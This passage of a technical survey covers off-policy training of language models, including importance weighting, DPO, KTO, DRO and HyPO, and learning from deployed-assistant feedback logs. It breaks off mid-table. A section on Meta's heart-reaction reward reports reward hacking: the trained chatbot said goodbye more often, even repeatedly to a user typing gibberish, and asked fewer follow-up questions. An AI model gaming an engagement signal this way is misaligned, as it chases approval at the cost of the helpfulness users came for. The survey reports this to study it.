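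Their own method combines centering with a clipped update ratio, and copies the policy's current parameters to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. It reached 51.9% with one refresh per run. Without refreshes, two of the three runs collapsed, even though their divergence from on-policy training looked normal when measured on the sampler's responses. The policy had moved to tokens that the initial model almost never produced. Importance weights and clipping act only on sampled tokens, so they could not correct this shift, just as IPS cannot evaluate responses missing from a log.

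Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and refreshed the sampler every 64 updates. At 8 and 32 billion parameters, training collapsed with token-level weights, clipped or unclipped, but remained stable when they added PPO's clip or a KL penalty towards a regularly updated reference. With the 4-billion-parameter model and responses from model versions up to 16 behind, the KL penalty averaged 48.4% on eight benchmarks and PPO's clip averaged 46.1%, apparently from a single run each.

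Bai and colleagues also explain why the penalty helps. Token-level weights alone generally bias the update. But if each token's reward also includes the KL penalty for all later tokens, the average update is zero at the best policy under the penalty and at no other, whichever older policies produced the responses. This extends the result of Cao and colleagues that a KL penalty can keep training at its optimum without full importance weights.

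### The learning rate can matter as much

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems. Without correction, accuracy collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch between the engines rose. Only token-level truncation prevented the collapse. Most of the other truncation and masking methods they tried just delayed it. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), however, sequence-level truncation at 8 delayed collapse longer than the other caps and masks compared. That paper studied stale samplers, so the best choice may depend on the source of the error.

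Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch low but slowed learning, so Zhang and colleagues reduced it gradually instead. They noticed that responses roughly tripled in length near step 110, well before the collapse. They then halved the learning rate about every 1.8 times that many steps until it reached a tenth of its initial value. This schedule kept training stable without importance weights, and adding it to token-level truncation further improved accuracy. A more precise number format alone did not prevent collapse. The factor of 1.8 comes from only two models, so it may not hold for others.

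Zhang and colleagues conclude that training partly causes the mismatch, which seems to conflict with the constant error that Li and colleagues measured. But Li's runs lasted only 40 steps and may have ended before the mismatch could grow. Zhang's measure also adds up differences over the whole response, so it increases with response length even if the error per token stays the same.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models without special corrections and found that the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between sampler refreshes. A developer who refreshes the sampler half as often should therefore halve the learning rate. Above the stable limit, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps before collapse, so a run that looks stable may still collapse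 later.

### Checked answers and recorded probabilities

Nearly all of these experiments used problems whose answers a program can check. With a reward model trained on human preferences, importance weights would make updates follow the model's scores more accurately, even when those scores are wrong, so they would not prevent over-optimisation. Several of the studies also left out the KL penalty towards the initial model that RLHF usually includes. That penalty might keep the policy closer to its sampler, so the frequency of collapse in RLHF may differ from what these studies found.

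Conditions for importance weighting are also much better here than in an old log of user feedback. The sampler can record the probability of every token it draws, and it is usually at most a few dozen updates behind the trainer. Li and colleagues note, though, that the records must reflect any sampling rule that excludes improbable tokens, and that the trainer must receive the original tokens, because splitting the text again can produce different ones. Old user logs rarely include such records and may come from a different model altogether. When importance weights fail in asynchronous training, the developer can refresh the sampler and draw new responses for a program to score, which is not possible with a log of past users' reactions.

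## Where do methods between the log and fresh sampling now stand?

Since 2023, researchers have developed many methods that combine the two approaches. They keep RLHF's goal of a high reward with a KL penalty, but learn from stored responses, as log-based methods do. Some need pairs of responses, while others need only one scored response per prompt, which is what a feedback log contains. Some methods still sample new responses, but less often than RLHF does, or only to compute the KL penalty.

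### One unknown number per prompt

Under a KL penalty, the best policy makes r − β log(π / π_ref) equal to the same value c for every response to a prompt. With ℓ(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] for the log ratio, this becomes

r(x, y) = β ℓ(x, y) + c(x).

The equation holds for any response, no matter which system produced it, so a developer who knew c(x) could adjust the policy until the equation held for every entry in a log, without propensities or new samples.

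In the three-response example with π_ref = μ and β = 0.2, c is 0.574, so the log ratio should be 2.13 for C and −0.87 for A. A's probability therefore falls to 0.42 times its old value. If the developer set c to zero, A would have to become 7.4 times as probable, which is impossible because its probability is already 0.70.

The exact value is c(x) = β log Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), which requires summing over all possible responses. Nobody can do this for text, so each method has to avoid computing c(x) exactly.

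### Stored pairs

With two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β [ℓ(x, y⁺) − ℓ(x, y⁻)].

For C and A in the example, the right-hand side is 0.2 · (2.13 + 0.87) = 0.6, which is exactly the difference between their rewards. The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference, so *Direct Preference Optimization* puts the right-hand side into the loss that normally trains a reward model:

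−log σ(β [ℓ(x, y⁺) − ℓ(x, y⁻)]).

This is the DPO loss, which trains the policy as if βℓ were the output of a reward model. The policy that minimises this loss is already the one RLHF would aim for with that reward. DPO needs pairs because c(x) would not cancel with a single score.

Each update raises the log probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻. As in reward-model training, pairs that the current scores rank in the wrong order get the most weight. In the paper's tests, a version without this weighting caused the model to degenerate.

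Giving up the separate reward model does not limit which preferences DPO can represent. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has a corresponding policy whose log ratios imply the same preferences. But training on a finite set of pairs may not find that policy, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log ratios. For example, doubling the preferred response's probability and leaving the other's unchanged gives the same loss as cutting them to a fifth and a tenth of their original values. In the second case, the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared, and the loss does not determine which ones.

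Tang and colleagues observed this in practice in their 2024 comparison of online and offline methods at Google DeepMind. The preferred responses in the dataset became less probable in all their runs, most of all in offline ones. They used identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed gap. The fixed target stops the gap from growing forever, but the two probabilities can still fall together.

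DPO doesn't need propensities, but it still matters where the responses came from, because the theory measures how far the policy moves from π_ref. If the pairs came from another model, the DPO paper recommends first training π_ref to imitate the preferred responses, so that it is closer to that model.

### One response with a thumbs up or down

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a loss for single responses that someone has marked as good or bad. Kahneman–Tversky optimization takes its name from two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. For each response, KTO maximises

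λ_D σ(β [ℓ(x, y) − z₀]) if the response is good,

λ_U σ(β [z₀ − ℓ(x, y)]) if it is bad,

where z₀ is the reference point and λ_D and λ_U set the importance of good and bad responses. In principle, z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from π_ref.

That choice would remove the unknown constant if each prompt had its own z₀. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the policy's own responses, so at the optimum

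ℓ(x, y) − KL = [r(x, y) − average reward of π on x] / β.

In the example, the divergence is 0.68, and C's log ratio exceeds it by 1.45, which equals (1.0 − 0.71)/0.2. A response would count as a gain if it was better than the policy's average answer to the same prompt.

Computing a separate z₀ for every prompt would require new samples, which take time, so KTO uses one estimate for a whole batch. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this estimate biased but convenient. Its main drawback is that a shared reference point does not account for differences in difficulty between prompts. Even so, removing z₀ altogether lowered accuracy on a grade-school math benchmark from 53.5% to 49.5%.

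KTO's S-shaped function σ also limits the influence of any one response. The update is largest when ℓ is near z₀ and shrinks as ℓ moves away in either direction. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, a good response whose log ratio is 50 below the reference point gets less than 3% of the maximum weight. DPO, by contrast, gives 99% of its maximum weight to a pair whose implicit scores differ by 5 in the wrong direction. KTO's small update helps when the label is wrong, but it also means the model may never learn from a correctly labeled response. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data.

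KTO's developers tested whether it works without paired responses by keeping only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a set of human conversations. With Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated KTO's answers above the dataset's target answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, although KTO had 72% less training data. With all the responses, KTO reached 65%. The 90% confidence intervals extend nearly four points on either side, so the results show that KTO was competitive with DPO, but not that it was better.

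In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO on Llama-7B after researchers discarded up to 90% of the good responses and raised λ_D, the weight on good responses, to compensate. They generally recommend giving good responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. Adjusting the weights this way is useful for logs in which one kind of reaction is much more common.

However, Ethayarajh and colleagues derived all these labels from comparisons, marking the preferred response in each pair as good and the rejected one as bad. Even when they kept only one response from a pair, its label recorded how it compared with another answer to the same prompt. A real user's thumbs down may instead be due to a difficult prompt. The experiment therefore shows that KTO can learn from unpaired labels, but not how well it handles differences in difficulty between prompts.

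### Learning the constant

Direct reward optimisation (DRO) estimates c(x) with a second network. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, trained a policy and a value network V(x) together to minimise the average over the log of

½ [r(x, y) − V(x) − β ℓ(x, y)]².

This is a regression form of the equation for the KL-penalised optimum. If the log contains the same responses that π_ref can give, only the best policy and the true constant together bring the loss to zero. The logging policy's probabilities affect how often each response contributes to the loss but not where the minimum lies, so the method needs no propensities.

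V acts as a baseline for the policy update, which raises the probability of a logged response if its reward exceeds V(x), lowers it if the reward falls short, and pulls the log ratio back towards zero. In RLHF a baseline only reduces noise, but Richemond and colleagues point out that when the responses come from another system, a wrong V biases the update.

Their bound on this error includes the importance weight that the method was meant to avoid. The log probability of any response under the resulting policy differs from its optimal value by at most

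(2/β) · max_y |error of V(x)| · |1 − π(y | x)/μ(y | x)|.

Suppose β = 0.2, V is off by 0.1, and the largest importance weight is 10. The bound then allows an error of 9 in the log probability, which is a factor of about 8,000 in the probability. Actual errors may be much smaller. An accurate V matters most when the policy has moved far from the logging policy.

When the log has only one response per prompt, the loss can be zero even if the policy stays at π_ref, because V can memorise the reward of each logged response. The uniqueness result rules this out only when the log covers all the responses to a prompt. With one response, learning depends on V being unable to memorise the rewards and having to predict a typical reward from what similar prompts have in common.

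Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback, a set of scored responses, using T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They used a larger model, PaLM 2, to judge the results.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO preferred to the supervised model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO preferred to the supervised model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO preferred to KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

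DRO's advantage over KTO is well outside the margin of error, but DRO used the numerical scores, while KTO received only whether each score was above or below its batch's average. The same prompt could also appear several times with different responses, which makes V easier to learn than in a log of unrelated requests. KTO came much closer to DRO on the larger model, so these results are weak evidence about models of current size.

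V also needed a network separate from the policy's. In shorter runs on the smaller model, sharing one network cut the win rate against the supervised model from 76.6% to 55.5%. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) objects that DRO treats the whole response as one action, so a developer with rewards for individual reasoning steps has to add them up and loses track of which step earned which reward. Its method treats a response as a series of decisions and learns a value for each.

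### Weighting the log by its rewards

The simplest method imitates the logged responses and gives better ones more weight:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ g(rᵢ) log π(yᵢ | xᵢ), with g never negative.

Keeping only the responses with a thumbs up is the special case in which g is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 otherwise. If π_ref produced the log, setting g(r) = exp(r/β) means the method trains the policy to imitate the KL-penalised optimum. Including the unknown constant would multiply the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, exp(−c(x)/β), so leaving it out changes how much the prompt counts in training but not which responses to it the policy should favour.

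This can still distort what the model learns. With β = 0.2, a mediocre answer to an easy prompt might have a reward of 0.9 and a weight of 90, while the best answer to a hard prompt might have a reward of 0.4 and a weight of 7.4. The easy prompt would then have much more influence on training. Subtracting an estimate of c(x) from the reward, as DRO does, would correct this.

The choice of g also determines how far the policy moves. In the three-response example, g(r) = r gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.10. The resulting policy has a value of 0.53, only slightly above the logging policy's 0.48, while the exponential weights with β = 0.2 reach 0.71.

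If a logging policy μ other than π_ref produced the log, imitating the KL-penalised optimum requires each weight to include the ratio π_ref(y | x)/μ(y | x), so developers again need the logging propensities. They can omit this ratio, but the training target then becomes μ exp(r/β), normalised, and the trained policy retains the logging policy's tendencies.

Because no weight is negative, this objective has the same degenerate solution as IPS with positive rewards, in which the model repeats the logged responses. The weights help only because a real model cannot fit every response equally well, or because training stops early. The token-level method that worked best in Lawrence and Riezler's semantic parsing experiments has the same structure, as do the log-probability objectives that Aouali recommends for very large action spaces.

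Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a variant that comes even closer to clipped importance weighting. They applied PPO's clipped objective to stored responses, with a reward of +1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones, and kept π_old fixed at π_ref. This amounts to treating π_ref as the logging policy, although much of the data came from elsewhere. The method did as well as DPO on all seven models tested except the 30-billion-parameter Llama. The result suggests that crude rewards can be enough when the loss limits how far each response's probability can move. Training was still unstable and sensitive to its settings, however.

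### Learning from written feedback

A written comment carries more information than a thumbs down. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses such comments without converting them into numbers. The model learns to predict a logged response from the prompt and the comment it received. To get a good answer after training, one adds a favourable comment to the prompt, for instance that the code is correct and efficient.

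If training succeeds, the model's probability for a response given a favourable comment is

π_ref(y | x) · P(favourable comment | x, y) / P(favourable comment | x).

This is the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1 and the logarithm of the chance of a favourable comment as the reward. The denominator corresponds to the unknown constant, which the method doesn't have to estimate because a language model's probabilities always sum to one. The method can also learn from both halves of a mixed comment, such as one that calls an answer correct but redundant.

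Conditioning on comments relies heavily on generalisation. If π_ref rarely writes excellent answers, the log contains few wholly favourable comments, and the model has to combine what it learned from partial praise. Luo and colleagues therefore add an online stage in which the model answers while conditioned on a favourable comment, receives a new comment, and trains on that. In their pilot experiments, the method matched or exceeded both GRPO and training on selected good responses. A simpler method of this kind, which labels each response only as good or bad, did worse than DPO in a comparison by Ethayarajh and colleagues, and the differences were significant for models of at least 13 billion parameters.

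### Partly fresh responses

A developer can also keep the DPO loss and replace the stored pairs from time to time:

1. A copy of the current policy draws two or more responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model, another language model or a program scores them, and the best and worst form a pair.
3. The policy trains on these pairs for a number of updates.
4. The developer copies the updated policy to the sampler and repeats the process.

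Training is fully online when the model that generates responses receives the trained model's weights after every update, and offline when it never does. Semi-online training copies the weights every few updates, and iterated DPO copies them only after a pass through a large set of prompts. The responses grow stale between copies, as in asynchronous training, but here the developer chooses the delay to make training simpler and cheaper.

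This helps only if something can label the new responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proposes hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which avoids that requirement. HyPO applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and uses fresh samples only to estimate the KL penalty. The estimate uses the log ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to each sample, so the samples need neither labels nor a reward model.

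The fresh KL penalty keeps the policy from shifting probability to responses that nobody compared, which the DPO loss alone allows. Suppose π_ref produces C once in a million samples, so that all stored pairs compare A with B. A policy that produces C 98% of the time and divides the rest between A and B in the right ratio has the same DPO loss as the intended policy. But its KL divergence from π_ref is about 13.4. With β = 0.2, the penalty is 2.7, far more than the reward for any response if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Almost all samples from this policy would be C, so the problem would show up immediately.

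### Does freshness matter when the labels are the same?

RLHF trains its reward model on the same pairs that DPO uses directly, so it is not obvious that sampling new responses should help. Tang and colleagues tested this on four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter model relabelled every pair in place of human judges. They used these labels either to train a policy offline or to train a preference model, which then labelled pairs of responses from the current policy. The policies and preference models usually had 770 million parameters.

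Both methods used the IPO loss, so the main difference was where the responses came from. The team tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline method but only one setting for the online method, which gave the offline method an advantage. Online training still produced better responses at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. With both methods, responses eventually got worse as the trained model moved further from the starting model.

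The team then looked for an explanation by changing one feature at a time. They first saved every pair from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. In the original order, this reproduces the online run, since the policy receives the same data at the same points. When the pairs were randomly shuffled, they brought little improvement over ordinary offline training except on the chat data, so a wider variety of responses was not enough. With only mild shuffling, performance held steady up to a point and then dropped sharply, so responses can be somewhat out of date without hurting performance. This is encouraging for semi-online training, although the experiment varied the order of saved data, not how often the sampler was updated.

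Better responses didn't solve the problem either. The researchers took pairs from a policy at the end of online training, whose answers were much better than the original ones, and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy was only slightly better than the supervised model. Pairs with at least one response from the supervised model worked better, so for offline training, similarity to the starting model mattered more than quality. This is apparently because training starts from the supervised model, which learns most from responses it might give.

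Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap slowly. But when the loss only raised the probability of the better response in each pair, the shuffled data did about as well as online training. The order of the data therefore seems to matter mainly when the loss also lowers the probability of the worse response. This is probably because lowering the probability of a response the policy no longer gives doesn't correct a current mistake, and can shift probability to responses that the data don't constrain.

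### What the reward model adds

Tang and colleagues also ran experiments that help explain why training a separate model on the pairs is worthwhile, even though the model can't contain more information than the pairs. They compared the preference model with offline policies of the same size, using the policies' log ratios as scores. On the training pairs, the preference model chose the better response 70–90% of the time, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The preference model was also more accurate on responses from online training, though its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data.

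Judging responses may be easier to learn than writing them. A preference model only has to output one number, whereas a policy's judgment depends on the probabilities it assigns to every token in two long responses. The experiment somewhat overstates the benefit for ordinary RLHF, because its preference model took both responses as input together, while a standard reward model scores each one separately.

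Among the offline policies, accuracy at classifying preference pairs had little relation to response quality. The online policies classified the original pairs no better than chance but generated the best responses. A developer who selects a DPO model by its accuracy on held-out pairs may therefore miss the one that generates the best responses.

### How much the stored data must cover

Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the gap. They call coverage global if the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) is bounded for every policy training could choose, and local if it is bounded only for policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee finding the best policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. The difference arises because RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own responses. Without global coverage, a policy trained with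 DPO can have an infinite KL divergence from π_ref, although the derivation of DPO starts from a KL penalty.

For text, global coverage is practically impossible, because π_ref would have to give every conceivable response a reasonable probability. Local coverage is a weaker requirement, but a small KL divergence still allows a few enormous probability ratios, so Song and colleagues have to assume that these ratios stay moderate. The same weakness of KL divergence led others to add a χ² penalty.

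"Coverage" has different meanings in the two studies, which is why their explanation seems to conflict with the shuffling experiment, in which wider coverage didn't help. The shuffled data covered the responses from one online run, at most a few hundred thousand texts, whereas the theorem concerns every response that a policy might give. Both results are consistent with the view that a stored set of pairs cannot control what happens to responses outside it.

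HyPO directly tests that view because it adds only a KL penalty computed on fresh samples. On summaries of Reddit posts, it had a lower KL divergence than DPO and a higher win rate as judged by GPT-4. It also did better on general chat benchmarks and overfitted less. Fresh sampling can therefore provide part of its benefit without new judgements. Song and colleagues did not analyse methods that also label the new samples.

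The theory also helps explain why the probabilities of both responses in a pair often fall together. This can be desirable if neither response is very good, because the model may have learned what makes one better and shifted probability towards answers that have more of it. That requires a model that generalises across responses, since one that treated each response separately could just as easily raise the probability of a bad answer.

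Cao and colleagues show another way to reduce the data coverage that offline updates need. If the developer shifts the method's group-average baseline by a constant, the log has to cover only the policy the developer hopes to match, rather than every possible policy. Lowering the baseline acts like adding a constant to every reward, which makes the policy more cautious by pulling it towards the stored responses. This pull causes trouble in ordinary log-based learning, but it can be useful in a controlled amount.

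### The case for staying offline

The best-known evidence for offline training comes from the paper *Direct Preference Optimization*. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and it matched or improved on the quality of PPO's summaries and single-turn answers. DPO needed little tuning and no sampling during training. If that result held generally, training a reward model and sampling fresh responses would be hard to justify.

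The main reply is that the comparison depended on how well PPO was working. According to Tang and colleagues, Xu and others (2024) re-examined the two methods, focusing on improving PPO's implementation. Song and colleagues report that Xu's online PPO then did better than DPO. PPO has many settings, so a poor result may come from too little tuning. The IPO experiments avoid this problem because they use the same loss for online and offline training, and online training did better there too.

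Offline training can still be a sensible choice when the best responses already lie within the stored data. Tang and colleagues cite Tajwar and others (2024), who found no clear gain from online training in that case. In Tang and colleagues' own chat results, imitating the preferred responses offline did about as well as the online version, and sometimes slightly better. Fresh responses therefore help most when the policy has to move beyond the stored data.

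All of these experiments used models far smaller than today's largest, and most used a model as the judge, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Every method also had reliable labels for each response or pair. The experiments therefore don't show whether fresh sampling would still help with a reward model trained on noisy user reactions, and the eBay study suggests it might not.

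### What developers combine

In a 2026 survey of research papers and developers' system reports, Zhao and colleagues find that strong systems often use several of these families of methods in sequence. Training on stored examples comes first and establishes useful behaviour. Preference training on stored pairs then mostly adjusts behaviour the model is already capable of, and online reinforcement learning corrects mistakes in the model's own responses. Some developers also reuse older samples during reinforcement learning, or finish by training the model on a stronger model's outputs. Zhao and colleagues describe this sequence as a broad pattern, not a fixed recipe.

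Single-response methods still have a role, though a smaller one. For example, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models to write code, a task where running the program can supply the good or bad label.

| Method | Source of responses | Form of label | Reward model | Propensities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | Logging policy | Score | No | Required |
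| Reward-weighted log-likelihood | Stored | Score or good/bad | No | Required for an exact correction if π_ref did not produce the log, but often left out |
| KTO | Stored | Good/bad | No | No |
| DRO | Stored | Score | No, but a value network | No |
| Feedback-conditional training | Stored, then optionally fresh | Written comment | No, but the online stage needs a source of comments | No |
| DPO | Stored | Comparison | No | No |
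| HyPO | Stored pairs, plus fresh responses for the KL penalty | Comparison | No | No |
| Iterated or semi-online DPO | Recent copies of the policy | Comparison, often derived from scores | Usually, or another automatic judge | No |
| RLHF with PPO | Current policy | Comparison for the reward model, score for the policy | Yes | No, apart from the probabilities recorded while sampling |

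## Can feedback logs from deployed assistants train language models today?

Companies and researchers train language models on feedback from deployed assistants by using it to train a reward model, build comparisons, or work out what a better answer would have been. They do not reweight the log. Some companies replace the log every few hours so that the feedback always concerns a recent version of the model.

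### What the logs hold

An assistant's log can contain thumbs up or down, requests for another answer, edits, and the user's next message. A coding tool also records which suggestions people accept and what happens to the code afterward.

Some of these signals are very rare. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a response, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages got one. Written reactions are more common. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. About 17% were negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. In a sample the team checked by hand, 86% of the neutral messages were simply new requests.

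Estimates of how much feedback a log contains also depend on the method. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used a different classifier and counted messages differently. They searched 148,715 WildChat conversations and found dissatisfaction in only 4.4% of messages and satisfaction in 1.3%.

Most users leave no feedback, and those who do are not a random sample. Shi and colleagues warn that their data overrepresent complaints because people comment more often when they are dissatisfied. A log of heart reactions instead overrepresents approval.

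Assistants usually sample their answers, so unlike a system with deterministic logging, they can give different answers to the same prompt, though they rarely answer the same prompt twice. When a user requests another answer, the assistant produces a second response, but the request alone doesn't show which response was better.

### Predicting a heart

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on users' heart reactions and then used it to grade new responses. Their data were a million production messages, 100,000 of them with a heart. The reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned to predict whether the user would react with a heart, given the response and up to ten earlier turns. They treated every message without a heart as a negative example, although many satisfied users presumably never react.

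If users heart one message in a thousand, 100,000 hearts come from about 100 million messages. Raising the share of hearted messages to 10% of the training data multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111, so a message with an average chance of a heart scores 10% instead of 0.1%. In principle, this doesn't change which of two messages scores higher.

The team chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. A rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. The team also tested the reward model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The average score it gave each version on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with that version's change in hearts in live tests.

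They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, the model generated four responses and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Three versions, which differed only in the weight given to the hearts reward, each answered at least a million prompts from real users. Meta reported the results itself.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
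|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

With a million prompts per version, these rates mean about 1,000, 1,100 and 1,280 hearts. The 95% confidence intervals for the two increases are 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. They assume that prompts are independent, but one user can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Han and colleagues describe the 28% increase as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety, but that claim is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

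The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often use a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their tone became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

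This failure occurred because a heart can mean "goodbye" as well as "good answer". It differs from the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, because the reward model was still predicting its target and real users did give more hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but had not tested this.

### Turning complaints into comparisons

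Developers can usually learn more from a complaint than from a missing heart, because a complaint describes what went wrong. Shi and colleagues used complaints to build preference pairs for DPO. They first had GPT-4 identify satisfaction and dissatisfaction using 18 criteria, such as thanks, requests for revision and factual errors. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators moderately on dissatisfaction (κ = 0.50) and more closely on satisfaction (κ = 0.69), about as much as people agreed with one another.

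GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted, for instance short and direct answers. In one version of the dataset, the response that had drawn the complaint became the rejected one, and GPT-4 wrote the preferred one using the summary as an instruction. In the other version, the model to be trained wrote both responses and was given the summary only when writing the preferred one. The version with GPT-4's responses contains 20,281 examples, and the sets made for three smaller models contain 9,194 to 11,509 examples each.

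Users never saw the preferred responses. In a check of 500 examples, a GPT-4 judge given the user's wishes chose the preferred response more than 70% of the time when GPT-4 had written it, but only about half the time when a smaller model had. The team therefore filtered the smaller models' pairs and kept all of GPT-4's.

To see what the complaints contributed, Shi and colleagues also trained on prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 picked the best of several newly generated responses to each prompt. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge, corrected for answer length.

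| Training data | Phi 3 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.3 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4's responses | 32.5 | 32.2 | 40.6 |
| User complaints, GPT-4's responses | 34.9 | 34.2 | 39.4 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, the model's own responses | 27.2 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| User complaints, the model's own responses | 29.0 | 30.1 | 42.6 |

Most of the improvement appeared without any user feedback. The complaints added 1 to 4 points in five of the six comparisons and lowered the score by about a point in the other. Even these differences may not be due to the feedback, because the two datasets also have different prompts. On 540 held-out examples from WildChat, the Llama 3 model trained on complaints and GPT-4's responses beat its UltraFeedback counterpart 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8% of the time. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge received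 a summary of the user's wishes, though training had used the same kind of summary.

### Turning complaints into scores

Peng and colleagues used the same source of conversations to train a reward model on single responses rather than pairs. They had a language model sort users' reactions into explicit rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction, and discarded messages with no clear signal. Because praise is rare, they counted relevant follow-up questions as positive. They also added about 12,000 positive examples by assuming a response was good if the user was pleased with a neighbouring response on the same topic. The final dataset had 186,000 labelled responses.

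With the four categories numbered from 1 to 4, the reward model learns three probabilities and adds them up:

score = 1 + P(category above 1) + P(category above 2) + P(category above 3).

If these are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The method assumes that the categories are ordered but not that they are equally spaced. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these scores can be compared across prompts, because they predict how satisfied the user will be. The reward model was better than conventional ones at separating well-received from badly received responses to different prompts. This was partly expected, because the same procedure produced the training and test labels. A low score can still mean that the request was hard to satisfy.

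Results were mixed on standard tests of choosing between two responses. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0 on RewardBench, where most conventional models scored about 90 or more. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore style and length, it scored 69.7, compared with 62.8 for the best conventional model. With the amount of data held constant, labels from ten times as many users gave a better reward model, which is an advantage of user logs over a small group of paid labellers.

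The team then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 20,000 new prompts. For each prompt, they sampled several responses from Llama and paired the best with the worst.

| Training | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 58.1 |
| Pairs drawn once, before training | 58.6 |
| Fresh pairs, scored by a conventional reward model | 60.4 |
| Fresh pairs, scored by the model trained on user reactions | 62.6 |

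Nearly all of the gain depended on drawing new responses during training. The comparison slightly favours fresh sampling, which chose from eight responses per prompt, while the offline version chose from four. The eBay star ratings had left open whether a reward model trained on noisy user reactions can guide fresh sampling. Even with that advantage, this result shows that it can, at least when the reactions are written and a capable language model has interpreted and filtered them first.

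### Learning from the words of a correction

Reducing a complaint to a label discards most of what the user wrote. Luo and colleagues kept the text by giving it to the model as an input, which the model still needs after training. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues had the model learn from the text during training so that it doesn't need the text as an input afterward.

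The method relies on the fact that a language model can often correct its answer once it has read the user's objection. Let o be the user's next message. For each token yᵢ of the logged response, the program computes

log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens).

The same model produces both terms, the first with the later message in its prompt and the second without it. Training makes tokens with a positive difference more probable and tokens with a negative difference less probable. Suppose a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and replies that the answer should have been one word. If including that reply in the prompt lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05, the comma's difference is −2.3, so training makes the comma less probable. An unrelated next message changes the probabilities very little, so it has little effect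 on training.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation, because the model with hindsight teaches the model without it. They trained on about 14,000 conversations, which gave 50,000 responses with a follow-up. One run used conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for containing feedback, and another used a random sample from WildChat. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

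| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
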